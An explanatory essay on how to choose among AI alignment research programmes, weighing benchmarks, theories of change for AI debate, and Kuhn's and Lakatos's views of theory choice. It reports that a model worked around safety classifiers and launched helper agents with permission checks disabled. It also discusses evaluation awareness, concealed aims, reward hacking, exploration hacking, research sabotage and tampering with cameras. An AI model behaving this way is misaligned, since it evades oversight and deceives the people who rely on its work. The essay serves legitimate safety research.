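# Choosing research programmes in AI alignment, and what benchmark success shows about safety

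## What is being chosen and what would count as progress

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the modern field back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who give a machine a purpose should make sure it is the purpose they want. AI safety is the wider effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides safety research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures and misuse.

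AI safety took shape as a field in the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a machine with general intelligence might end or permanently damage human civilisation. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that fear into a technical agenda of five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose), oversight of work too large or difficult for people to check, safe exploration, and reliable behaviour in conditions unlike those of training.

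A system can do what its designers intended and still cause harm. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its owners wished, may also polarise its audience. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues more generally that developers who equate safety with meeting the designers' intent overlook the harms that a well-meant specification can produce.

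Researchers also disagree about what "aligned" means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals. The first is that a system reliably does the tasks its developers set. The second is that it does not create or worsen bad social trends. The third, which is closest to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concern, is that a very capable future system should not pursue aims that lead it to take control from people. These ideals can conflict. Work that makes a chatbot invent fewer facts improves reliability and may reduce misinformation, but someone worried about a takeover may object that it also makes the system more competent, and so more able to evade oversight if its aims are bad.

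A research programme, which alignment researchers usually call an "agenda", is a sustained line of research with shared assumptions, methods and target problems. The consultancy Arb Research lists dozens of them in its annual review of technical AI safety. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and describe the survey as shallow, but it is a convenient overview. Four of its programmes show how different the options are.

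- Training on human feedback adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. Post-training teams at most AI companies do this work, and its supporters generally expect dangerous behaviour to develop gradually and to be hard for a model to conceal.
- Interpretability looks inside a model, at the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers hope to identify what those internal parts do, so that they can detect a dangerous aim even when the model's outward behaviour is faultless.
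- Scalable oversight asks how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided. In debate, AI systems argue against each other, on the bet that true claims are ultimately easier to defend than false ones; in weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model supplies the training signal for a stronger one.
- The mathematical theory of agents, or agent foundations, tries to define notions such as agency and optimisation precisely enough to prove what any aligned system would have to satisfy. Most of this work needs no present-day model at all.

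Arb Research also records how bad a situation each programme is meant to handle. It labels training on feedback "average" case, and labels debate, agent foundations and the reverse-engineering branch of interpretability "worst-case". An average-case method can succeed if models are broadly cooperative, but a worst-case method has to hold up even when a capable system works against its overseers, and that is far harder to demonstrate.

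Some alignment research aims to limit harm if training fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses earlier authors' terms, "forward alignment" for training and design methods and "backward alignment" for monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls. Someone who doubts that any training method will work in time can still choose among backward alignment programmes.

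### Who chooses, and what they can lose

Individual researchers choose first, when they decide what to learn. Someone who spends five years on the mathematics of agents cannot easily switch to building monitors, and if the programme fails, much of that training loses its value. Researchers keep some of this freedom inside companies. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that he seldom gets to assign people to projects: "they're going to work on what they're going to work on."

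Laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, decide where their staff and computing power go. Late in 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, postponed the start of training for its next generation from November to January and moved dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards, as HuffPost Greece reported in *Anthropic*. A laboratory that backs the wrong programme may release a dangerous system because it trusts a safeguard that does not work. It may also drift towards work that improves its product. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a critic's charge that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". Outsiders would find this charge hard to settle, because a model that follows instructions better is both safer in some respects and easier to sell.

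Public funders include the UK's AI Security Institute and Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Philanthropic funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also paid for Arb Research's review, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A funder can waste money on a programme that fails, or on one that companies would have paid for anyway. It can also refuse the only grant that would have kept research on a good idea going. This last mistake goes unnoticed because nobody sees the results of research that never took place.

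### Why the choice is hard

The systems of most concern may not exist yet, so researchers test their ideas on weaker ones and hope the findings carry over. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes training misaligned models on purpose to learn how misalignment arises. Small changes to the company's normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. But the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview's much greater capability "significantly limits" its confidence that the findings would generalise. All these models came from the same company and shared a general design. The gap between them and a system of the 2030s is wider and of unknown size. *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, CADE's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,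 notes that progress towards 2030 could slow, plateau or accelerate.

Tests can also miss failures because they are rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. The company found them in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. If the true rate were 0.01%, a test of 1,000 independent outputs would have about a 90% chance of finding no failures, while ten million outputs in ordinary use would contain about 1,000.

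Other failures may stay hidden because models behave differently when tested. *The Singapore Consensus* treats evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a present difficulty for safety testing. The limitations section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that it may be more common than the company believes. In the extreme case, a model with bad aims would do nothing suspicious for months, because discovery would defeat those aims. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to the level of Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview. It judged that such models lacked the skill to keep up the concealment without slipping, but this reason becomes weaker as that skill grows.

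Success in alignment research is harder to demonstrate than success in building a faster chess program, whose games people can see. A successful alignment researcher can point only to a disaster that did not occur, and that might not have occurred anyway. Passing every test supports a claim of success only to the extent that the tests could have caught the failure.

### Three things called progress

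People who report progress in alignment may mean that current models behave better, in that they give fewer harmful answers, make fewer false claims about their own work, and respect the limits users set. Developers can measure these improvements directly, and customers notice them.

People who claim progress in alignment may mean that researchers have better methods. An auditing technique has improved if it finds hidden flaws that the old technique missed, and a supervision technique has improved if weaker overseers catch more of a stronger system's errors. Better methods need not make current models look better, and a better audit may well make a model look worse by revealing problems it already had.

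Or they may mean that future systems pose less risk than they would have without the research. This is what most funders of alignment work are paying for, and nobody can observe it directly. Current behaviour and better methods are evidence for it only if an argument connects them to systems not yet built. Jha and colleagues similarly urge researchers to distinguish alignment as a high-level ideal from the "alignment proxies" they measure in experiments.

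Claude Mythos Preview shows how current behaviour can improve while risk does not fall. In April 2026 Anthropic called it the best-aligned model the company had released, and in the same document rated the overall risk from the model's own misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic was blunter in the model's system card, quoted in the post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, where it wrote that the model probably poses "the greatest alignment-related risk of any model we have released to date".

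The two judgements are compatible because behaviour is only one component of risk. A more capable model can do greater harm when it does act badly. Ordinary users often find its work harder to follow, and users who trust it give it more freedom and watch it less. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology highlights Anthropic's own comparison with mountaineering, in which a careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because clients hire the experienced guide for the dangerous climbs.

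A model that misbehaves less often per task can still do more harm in total. In an invented example, an older model carries out one million unsupervised tasks a month and misbehaves seriously in one task out of 100,000, which gives 10 serious failures a month. Its successor misbehaves half as often, in one task out of 200,000, but is so useful that people give it six million tasks a month, which gives 30 failures. If each of those failures also does twice as much damage, the expected harm is six times what it was.

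| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised tasks a month | 1,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Serious failures per task | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Serious failures a month | 10 | 30 |
| Damage per failure (older model = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Expected harm a month | 10 | 60 |

For the people who worked on aligning Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview was a future system, and by Anthropic's own account it was riskier than Opus 4.6. Their research may still have been useful, since an equally capable model with worse training would presumably have been even more dangerous. The value of the research is that difference in danger, which nobody has measured.

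The risk ratings are judgements, and can change for reasons other than a change in the models. By the start of September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". In its August risk report, it had attributed this to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Meanwhile, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, and slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agreed with the rating of "low" for the next model in the series, but described such marginal assessments as "a function of vibes".

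### Two uses of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A safety benchmark scores AI models on a property that people think is relevant to safety, such as how often a model refuses to help with a crime. Because the tasks and the rule stay the same, anyone can compare two models or follow one company's models over several years.

The more familiar use of a benchmark is to score different models on the same tasks. If one model refuses 92 of 100 dangerous requests and another refuses 97, the second ranks higher on refusal. The scores don't directly show which training method caused the difference, or how either model would behave outside those 100 requests.

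Benchmarks can also grade alignment methods, using test problems whose answers the experimenters already know. For example, they might train a secret aim into five of ten copies of a model, then give all ten to an auditing team that does not know which were altered. If the team's method flags four of the five altered copies and one of the five clean ones, it has caught 80% of the planted aims with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Researchers can then compare other methods on the same ten copies. The score measures how well the auditing method works on planted aims, and the audit has not made any of the copies safer. The score also does not show whether the method would find an aim that nobody planted.

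A programme can show progress on one use and none on the other. Training on human feedback produces models that score well, so it looks productive when judged by model scores. Interpretability may leave those scores unchanged and still help auditors find more of the aims deliberately planted in a model. A funder who looks only at model scores will tend to favour programmes that change models over programmes that examine them.

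The people who build safety benchmarks have doubts about them even as a way to score models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of these developers, from universities and industry, for *Between Rigor and Reality*. The developers hoped their benchmarks would measure and guide progress, allow comparison across companies and hold companies to account, but they often did not know whether anyone used them for these purposes. Those in industry did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations, relying instead on deliberate attacks on their systems, user logs and user feedback. One thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks for public relations, and another worried that the scores give developers "a false sense" of safety. Five people recruited through professional networks and social media cannot represent the whole field, but their doubts are notable because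 benchmark developers have reason to think well of benchmarks.

A good score may justify more work on a method without justifying trust in it. Philosophers of science call these two attitudes pursuit and acceptance. Accepting a theory or method means relying on it as established, as a laboratory does when it releases a model because an audit found nothing wrong. Pursuing it means working to develop it, which can be reasonable long before anyone should accept it, though philosophers disagree about when.

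## Setting out how a programme is meant to make AI safe

A theory of change for a research programme is the chain of steps by which its results are meant to make AI systems safer. It is easiest to examine as a series of claims, each of which could be false: that an experiment will come out a certain way, that researchers can turn the result into a working method, that developers will adopt the method, and that using it will reduce risk. A funder can then ask which claim is weakest and what evidence would make it seem more or less likely.

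### A chain of claims for debate

Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, is a good example because its supporters have written out much of the chain. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research. The company wants to know that the agent will not sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, on a task that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

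A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one rests on four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as anyone could.
- An agent that plays that well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Retraining during use stops the error rate from rising much above that fraction.
- The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

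The tolerance claim requires that the most damage one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions the agent makes before developers retrain it, be small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can do at most 1 unit of damage and developers retrain after every 100 decisions, the company can lose at most about 100 units before a correction. The argument fails if a single decision can cause a catastrophe, because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines, and they list the research that is missing.

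*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying systems after developers have built them, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. A funder can partly avoid this problem by asking for the chain of claims before the research starts, when researchers can still change the plan if a claim is weak.

A funder's chain has to begin earlier than the safety case does, with an experimental result. One such result comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper from August 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong answers that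 the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge ruled, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

The table turns the theory into four claims with invented probabilities. Each probability assumes that the claims in the rows above it are true.

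| Step | Claim | Probability, given the rows above | Chance that the chain holds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Debate training reliably reduces reward hacking on tasks that researchers can check | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Method | It also keeps slightly superhuman research agents mostly honest on questions that people cannot check | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Adoption | Leading companies train their research agents this way | 0.6 | 0.24 |
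| Reduced risk | The remaining errors are too few for an agent to sabotage the research | 0.7 | 0.17 |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.168, or about 17%, so the whole chain probably fails even though no single step looks hopeless.

The result scores less than 1 because the evidence conflicts. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent experiments by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but reward hacking got worse, as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The DeepMind team had the same problem in early runs. Critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words per critique solved this, but left critics less room to explain a subtle mistake.

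The probability of 0.5 for the method covers the first three claims of the safety case, so it implies about 0.8 for each of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). That may be too high. If each were 0.6, the probability for the method would fall to 0.22, and the probability for the whole chain to about 0.07.

Evidence from outside mathematics is mixed as well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, after arranging for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI adviser produced no gain. Weaker AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3%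 to 78.9%, though that fall could be chance. This matters for the safety case because its judge is an AI model that imitates human judgement. Carro and colleagues did not test judges trained to imitate people, so their result suggests a possible problem with that step but does not establish one. They also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be chance.

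The chain can also show where more research would help most. Raising the method's probability by 0.1 would add 3.4 percentage points to the total, and raising the result's by 0.1 would add 2.1. Another experiment on mathematics would therefore be the better choice only if it were considerably cheaper, or more likely to succeed, than work on questions that nobody can check.

### Dependent steps and other routes

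Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier claims being true. A funder who asks an expert, as a separate question, how likely companies are to adopt debate will get too low a number, because the answer also covers cases where debate does not work. Suppose companies would adopt it with probability 0.6 if the result and the method hold up, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The overall chance of adoption is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. Using 0.30 instead of 0.6 in the multiplication gives about 8%, half the correct figure.

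Assuming independence can also make a programme look safer than it is. In the debate safety case, judges with a consistent bias would reward certain wrong answers during training, and retraining would not remove those answers because it relies on the same judges. Buhl and colleagues suggest adding other arguments, such as ones based on tests of the agent's behaviour or studies of its internal workings. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of being wrong for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. If they share a flaw, that chance could be close to 20%.

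Debate could also help in ways that the chain leaves out, so another common mistake is to read 17% as the programme's whole value. Buhl and colleagues think progress on debate would help people evaluate alignment research done by AI systems. If that route had a 10% chance of success, independent of the chain, the chance that at least one of the two succeeds would be 1 − (0.832 × 0.9), or about 25%.

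A programme adds less value if other programmes would prevent the same harm. If ordinary monitoring would have stopped the same sabotage in 40% of the cases where debate succeeds, the chance that debate makes the difference falls from 16.8% to about 10% (0.168 × 0.6). A funder needs the smaller number when deciding whether to fund debate if monitoring is already funded.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, object to demanding such chains. They argue that accidents in complex systems seldom result from a line of events with a single root cause. Research may reduce risk through what they call diffuse factors, by making a safety feature cheaper, improving the tools that operators use to monitor a system, or changing what engineers regard as normal practice. Requiring every project to name the failure it prevents would exclude this work.

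A single chain of steps would undervalue work with diffuse benefits, but such work still relies on claims that could be false. Someone who says that cheaper monitoring will make companies monitor more can estimate how much cheaper it will be and how companies responded to earlier savings. Without some claim of this kind, people could justify almost any project by saying that it improves safety culture.

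### Tests that alignment researchers have proposed

The writer of a chain of claims can overlook a step, and a standard set of questions helps to catch the omission. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asks four questions of any proposal for training an advanced system. The first two are about safety. Outer alignment asks whether people would like a model that truly pursued the training objective. Inner alignment asks whether training produces a model that pursues that objective, rather than one that merely scores well on it. The other two are about competitiveness. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead could train a system this way without losing that lead, and performance competitiveness if the finished system can do the work that people want from advanced AI. Hubinger includes these because doing nothing is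 safe in itself but helps nobody, since someone else will build the system anyway.

Hubinger applied the questions to a version of debate in which the debaters can also inspect each other's internal workings.

The outer alignment of debate depends on whether honesty is the winning strategy. If arguments with many parts are harder to defend, whether or not they are true, a debater will sometimes do better with a simple falsehood.

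**Inner alignment.** Hubinger saw difficulties in using the debaters to police each other. One of them has to argue for answers that it does not believe, so a ban on all deception would conflict with the game. Teaching debaters to catch deception also seems to require deceptive models to practise on, which developers want to avoid making. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training will not reinforce them. They want evidence that the model is not giving up large rewards in this way, but admit that nobody yet knows how to get it. Kenton and colleagues found that training raised accuracy even in models whose prompts told them to misbehave, but this is weak evidence about inner alignment, since an aim given in a prompt is not one that the model has learned to protect.

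**Training competitiveness.** Self-play had already produced strong systems for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, which counted in debate's favour. Human judges would slow training down, so Hubinger suggested training a model to predict their verdicts. The DeepMind experiment used an AI judge, but training was still slower because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable and used only half of each training batch to improve the solutions.

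**Performance competitiveness.** A theorem supports debate on this criterion. If the debaters are arbitrarily strong and can cross-examine each other, they can convince a judge with modest computing power of the right answer to any problem in NEXP, a very large class of problems whose solutions may take exponentially long even to check. No real model is arbitrarily strong, so Hubinger warned that the practical advantage might be small.

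In the worked chain, the two alignment questions mainly concern the method, and the two competitiveness questions mainly concern adoption. A programme with excellent answers about honesty may still have a weak chain because its training costs too much.

### Searching for a story in which the method fails

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes an algorithm, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a system that is badly misaligned or too weak to compete. The story need not be likely, only consistent with what people know about the world. If he finds one, he changes or drops the algorithm. Otherwise, he specifies it in more detail, which makes failures easier to find.

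Debate has been through one such cycle. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. In early versions of the game, a debater had to point out the flaw in an opponent's argument or lose, so a dishonest debater could use an obfuscated argument to force a draw. This was a plausible story of failure, so Buhl and colleagues build their safety case on a newer protocol, in which one model divides its conclusion into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. The designers set the rewards so that a debater who obfuscates should lose.

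The repair brought new difficulties. It works only if small changes in those probabilities leave the final answer unchanged, and Buhl and colleagues give no evidence that this holds. Where the condition fails, the protocol returns no answer, which is safe but not useful. They also describe another way a debater could cheat, by using a word in different senses in different parts of the argument. A judge who sees only one small part would not notice.

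Christiano also tells a story in which debate as a whole fails. Suppose an AI learns to predict the world by searching through an enormous number of possible models of it. The model it finds makes valuable predictions about things that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. The search was too large to divide into steps that debaters could argue over, so people cannot check why the model makes the predictions it does. A less careful competitor overtakes them if they refuse to rely on the model, but if they do rely on it, the AI might choose a plan that secretly tampers with the cameras to make a disaster look like a success.

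By Christiano's standard, a story like this is reason enough for the researcher to keep working on the method. A funder would need more than this to abandon debate, since a method that fails in a strange case may still prevent most of the likely failures. ARC acknowledges that its approach may also miss strategies that work because realistic models have a helpful structure. In return, researchers can reject many ideas on paper without building them.

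### Asking whether the work also advances capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask how research affects general capability, which the other tests omit. Greater capability can raise risk even while behaviour improves, so research that improves a safety measure by making models generally smarter has an uncertain effect on risk. They call such gains in general ability "capabilities externalities". Their questionnaire asks researchers how a project improves safety more than capability, how it might speed up dangerous developments, and whether it advances tasks that capability researchers already work on.

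Debate does not easily pass this test. Mathematical reasoning is a standard aim of capability research, and debate training made the DeepMind model better at it. Kenton and colleagues can reply that they used mathematics only because its answers are checkable, and that they care more about the judge staying reliable than about two extra points of accuracy. The safety case has a deeper problem, because Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika would separate honesty from accuracy. A model becomes more accurate by knowing more, which is a gain in capability, and more honest by asserting only what it believes. On their view, a debate programme would have a clearer claim to improve safety if it showed that debate makes a model more honest than one that knows just as much. Measuring honesty and accuracy separately takes some care, and a later section discusses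 how to do it.

This test also conflicts with Hubinger's. A method that makes a system more useful scores well on performance competitiveness and badly on capabilities externalities. A method that barely changes capability in either direction does well on both tests, but some programmes cannot offer one. Someone who expects companies to build powerful systems soon whatever safety researchers do will give more weight to Hubinger's question, because a safe method does no good if nobody uses it. Someone who thinks slower progress would provide valuable time will give more weight to Hendrycks and Mazeika's.

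### Working where measurement is easy

Hendrycks and Mazeika count a problem as more tractable, meaning that extra effort would achieve more, if researchers are making progress on measurable benchmarks for it. Critics say this criterion leads researchers to choose the wrong problems. Nate Soares and John Wentworth, two alignment theorists, argue that researchers avoid the hard parts of alignment and work where measurement is easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there.

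The introductory post *ai risk intro 2 solving the problem* summarises a related view, which its holders call deconfusion. They argue that people do not yet understand what they mean by intelligence, values or optimisation. Until people do, any work on aligning a generally intelligent system may be useless and is certainly unreliable, so conceptual work should come first.

The DeepMind experiment has the feature that worries these critics, because the team tested debate on questions whose answers people could check, even though debate is meant for questions where they can't. A judge who can follow a proof may still be unable to evaluate a plan for a research programme, where much depends on taste and experience that nobody can put into an argument.

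Researchers who favour repeated experiments on present models reply that only this work gives them feedback. Without known answers, the DeepMind team could not have seen the judge's verdicts getting worse. The team saw critics winning by length only when it ran the training. Experiments with human debaters also helped reveal the problem of obfuscated arguments, which theorists then worked on for years. A purely conceptual programme can go wrong for years with nothing to correct it, although ARC's search for failure stories provides some criticism on paper. Christiano himself favours doing theory and experiments in parallel, partly because experiments may reveal problems that nobody imagined.

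Which side is right depends on whether the failures that matter in future systems will appear first, in a milder form, in systems that people can safely test and correct. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working on future systems, and that a method that will work has a 90% chance of passing today's tests. If dangerous failures appear early, a method that will eventually fail might have only a 30% chance of passing today. A pass then raises the chance that the method works from 50% to 75%. If the failures appear only in much more capable systems, a method that will eventually fail also has a 90% chance of passing, and passing any number of these tests leaves the chance that the method works at 50%.

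Experiments on current models can teach us about later systems for one kind of failure and not for another. Current models already exploit careless judges, so experiments on judge error probably teach us something about later systems. Exploration hacking, however, requires a model that understands its own training and has a reason to resist it. If today's models rarely do this, that is weak evidence about how a more capable model with more to hide would behave. A debate programme could reasonably spend its experimental budget on judges and its theoretical effort on exploration hacking.

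### Different goals under one name

In the worked chain, the last claim was reduced risk, meaning a lower chance that an agent would sabotage research. Someone with a different aim would end the chain with a different claim and might rank debate differently.

Jha and colleagues trace part of the conflict between their three ideals of alignment to different ideas of where harm comes from. People who fear a takeover worry about competent systems with bad aims, while many who focus on social harm worry about incompetent ones, such as a policing tool that has learned false associations from biased data. Another part comes from the difference between checking that a system does what its developers want and checking that it does nothing they would object to. Developers can test whether a system does what they want on a fixed task, but nobody can list everything it should not do. A model trained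 until its written reasoning looks harmless does what its developers asked, but it may also have learned to hide its intentions.

The DeepMind result is already a modest success for debate if the aim is reliability, but only the first step in an uncertain chain if the aim is to prevent takeover. For someone concerned with social harm, the human experiment is both encouraging and worrying, because debate helped people abandon false beliefs but the same research could teach companies how to build more persuasive systems. The safety case is of little use to this person, since it excludes questions that involve value judgements.

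Jha and colleagues consider the reply that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. They accept that some projects serve several ideals at once. For example, filtering harmful material out of training data may reduce both social harm and the risk of takeover while largely preserving useful abilities. But they deny that the ideals are generally compatible, and a few shared projects would not show that they are. The disagreement is also about facts as well as values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give low priority to preventing one must generally think it unlikely, and evidence could change their minds.

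A funder cannot rank every alignment programme on a single scale without first deciding how much each goal matters and how likely each harm is. The funder can make that decision openly by writing a version of the last claim in the chain from research to safety for each goal, and estimating each version separately. If debate scores 0.7 on preventing sabotage and close to zero on reducing social harm, averaging the two scores would hide the reason for backing it.

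## Weighing problems already solved against problems a programme promises to solve

A funder who has decided which goal matters most may still have to choose among several programmes that aim at it, some with long records and others with little more than an idea. Philosophers of science have studied choices like this in the history of physics and chemistry, and Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Larry Laudan gave three of the best-known answers. Kuhn wrote of paradigms, Lakatos of research programmes and Laudan of research traditions, and each meant something close to a research programme in alignment.

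### Kuhn on choosing with little evidence

A paradigm is an achievement, such as Ptolemy's calculations of planetary positions, that scientists in a field take as the model for their later work. Kuhn argues in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that a paradigm gains its status by doing better than its competitors on a few problems that people in the field consider acute, even if it solves none of them completely. At the start its success is "largely a promise of success", and scientists may spend their whole careers working to fulfil that promise.

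A new theory may have solved very few problems at first. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy predicted the positions of the planets hardly better than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Lavoisier's oxygen theory could not at first account for the many new gases chemists were discovering. Opponents could fairly say that the new theory was little better than the old one where the old one was failing, and worse elsewhere. Kuhn writes that the sciences would have had very few major revolutions if hard-headed judges had compared only the problems each side had solved. Early converts have to decide "less on past achievement than on future promise", and he calls this a decision made on faith.

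Kuhn thinks people need some basis for this faith, though it need not be rational or turn out to be correct. Usually the old paradigm has fallen into crisis, and something about the new one, perhaps only its elegance, persuades a few scientists that it is on the right track. He admits that people who follow such hunches are often wrong. But a new theory needs a few competent supporters to develop it until ordinary arguments support it, and those arguments then persuade the rest.

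Most of Kuhn's examples are theories that were eventually accepted. They show that a good idea can start with a poor record, which is a reason not to reject a young programme merely for having one. But before funding such programmes, a funder would also need to know how often ideas with poor records turn out to be good, and Kuhn's examples don't show that.

Critics accused Kuhn of reducing the choice between theories to "mob psychology". He replied in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* that scientists do share standards, and he named five of them:

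- **Accuracy:** what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations.
- **Consistency:** the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters.
- **Scope:** it explains much more than it was designed to explain.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads scientists to new phenomena, or to new relationships among known ones.

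These standards do not settle a choice, because each is imprecise and they often conflict. Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in that it needed one circle instead of two to explain the rough motion of each planet, but it made calculating a planet's position on a given night no simpler. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since the accepted physics of falling stones and water pumps required a stationary earth. Even accuracy could favour either of two rival theories. The oxygen theory explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists could disagree about which of these mattered more without breaking any rule.

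The conflict between standards may be worse than Kuhn thought. Suppose that accuracy ranks three programmes A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three standards, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so majority rule picks no winner. Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, shows that every method of combining such rankings violates at least one of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. The philosopher Samir Okasha applied the theorem to Kuhn's standards and concluded that they cannot determine a choice at all. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* replies by drawing on the role Kuhn gave to scientists' subjective judgement. Another way out is to use more information than rankings contain. If we can say how much better A is than B on each standard, and how much each standard matters, we can add up the weighted scores.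 Laudan's method requires judgements of this kind.

### Lakatos on predictions and patches

Lakatos thought Kuhn had left the choice to psychology, and he wanted a more objective test. His essay in Lakatos and Musgrave, *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, describes an imaginary physicist who believes in Newton's laws and finds a planet straying from its predicted path. The physicist suggests that an unseen second planet is pulling on it. When a larger telescope reveals nothing, he suggests that a cloud of dust hides the second planet. When a satellite detects no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. He can keep adding such explanations indefinitely, so no single observation forces him to give up Newton's laws.

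Lakatos therefore judges a series of theories by the changes from one version to the next. The series is theoretically progressive if each version keeps the successes of the last and also predicts some new fact, meaning one that earlier knowledge made unlikely or impossible. Predicting a second white swan after seeing the first would not count. The series is empirically progressive if some of those predictions turn out to be true. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. In the story of the planet, each rescue predicted something new, but nobody found the planet, the cloud or the field, so the programme was degenerating.

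Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques in their debate experiment because critics were winning by writing longer ones. So far the limit is a patch, because it has fixed only the failure that prompted it. Lakatos would count it as progress if the team used their explanation, that the judge favours length, to predict a failure they had not yet seen, perhaps in debates about medicine, and then found it. A good result on another set of similar mathematics problems would add only one more confirmation of the same kind.

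Lakatos thought scientists should not drop a programme as soon as it begins to degenerate, and should shelter a young one from established competitors for a while. The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of particles, lagged behind a rival for decades before overtaking it in 1905 with an account of Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny grains in a liquid. In his view, scientists have an objective reason to reject a programme only when a rival explains the programme's past successes and also predicts further new facts. By rejecting a programme Lakatos meant deciding to stop working on it, so his standard applies to a funder's decision about whether to pursue one.

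In another essay in the same volume, Paul Feyerabend objected that this standard has no practical force without a time limit. A programme that looks degenerate may be at the start of a long advance. If scientists may wait for it to recover, he asked, "why not wait a little longer?" But any fixed limit would seem arbitrary and would risk ending good programmes too early, the fault Lakatos had found in cruder rules. Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos's standards were a "verbal ornament".

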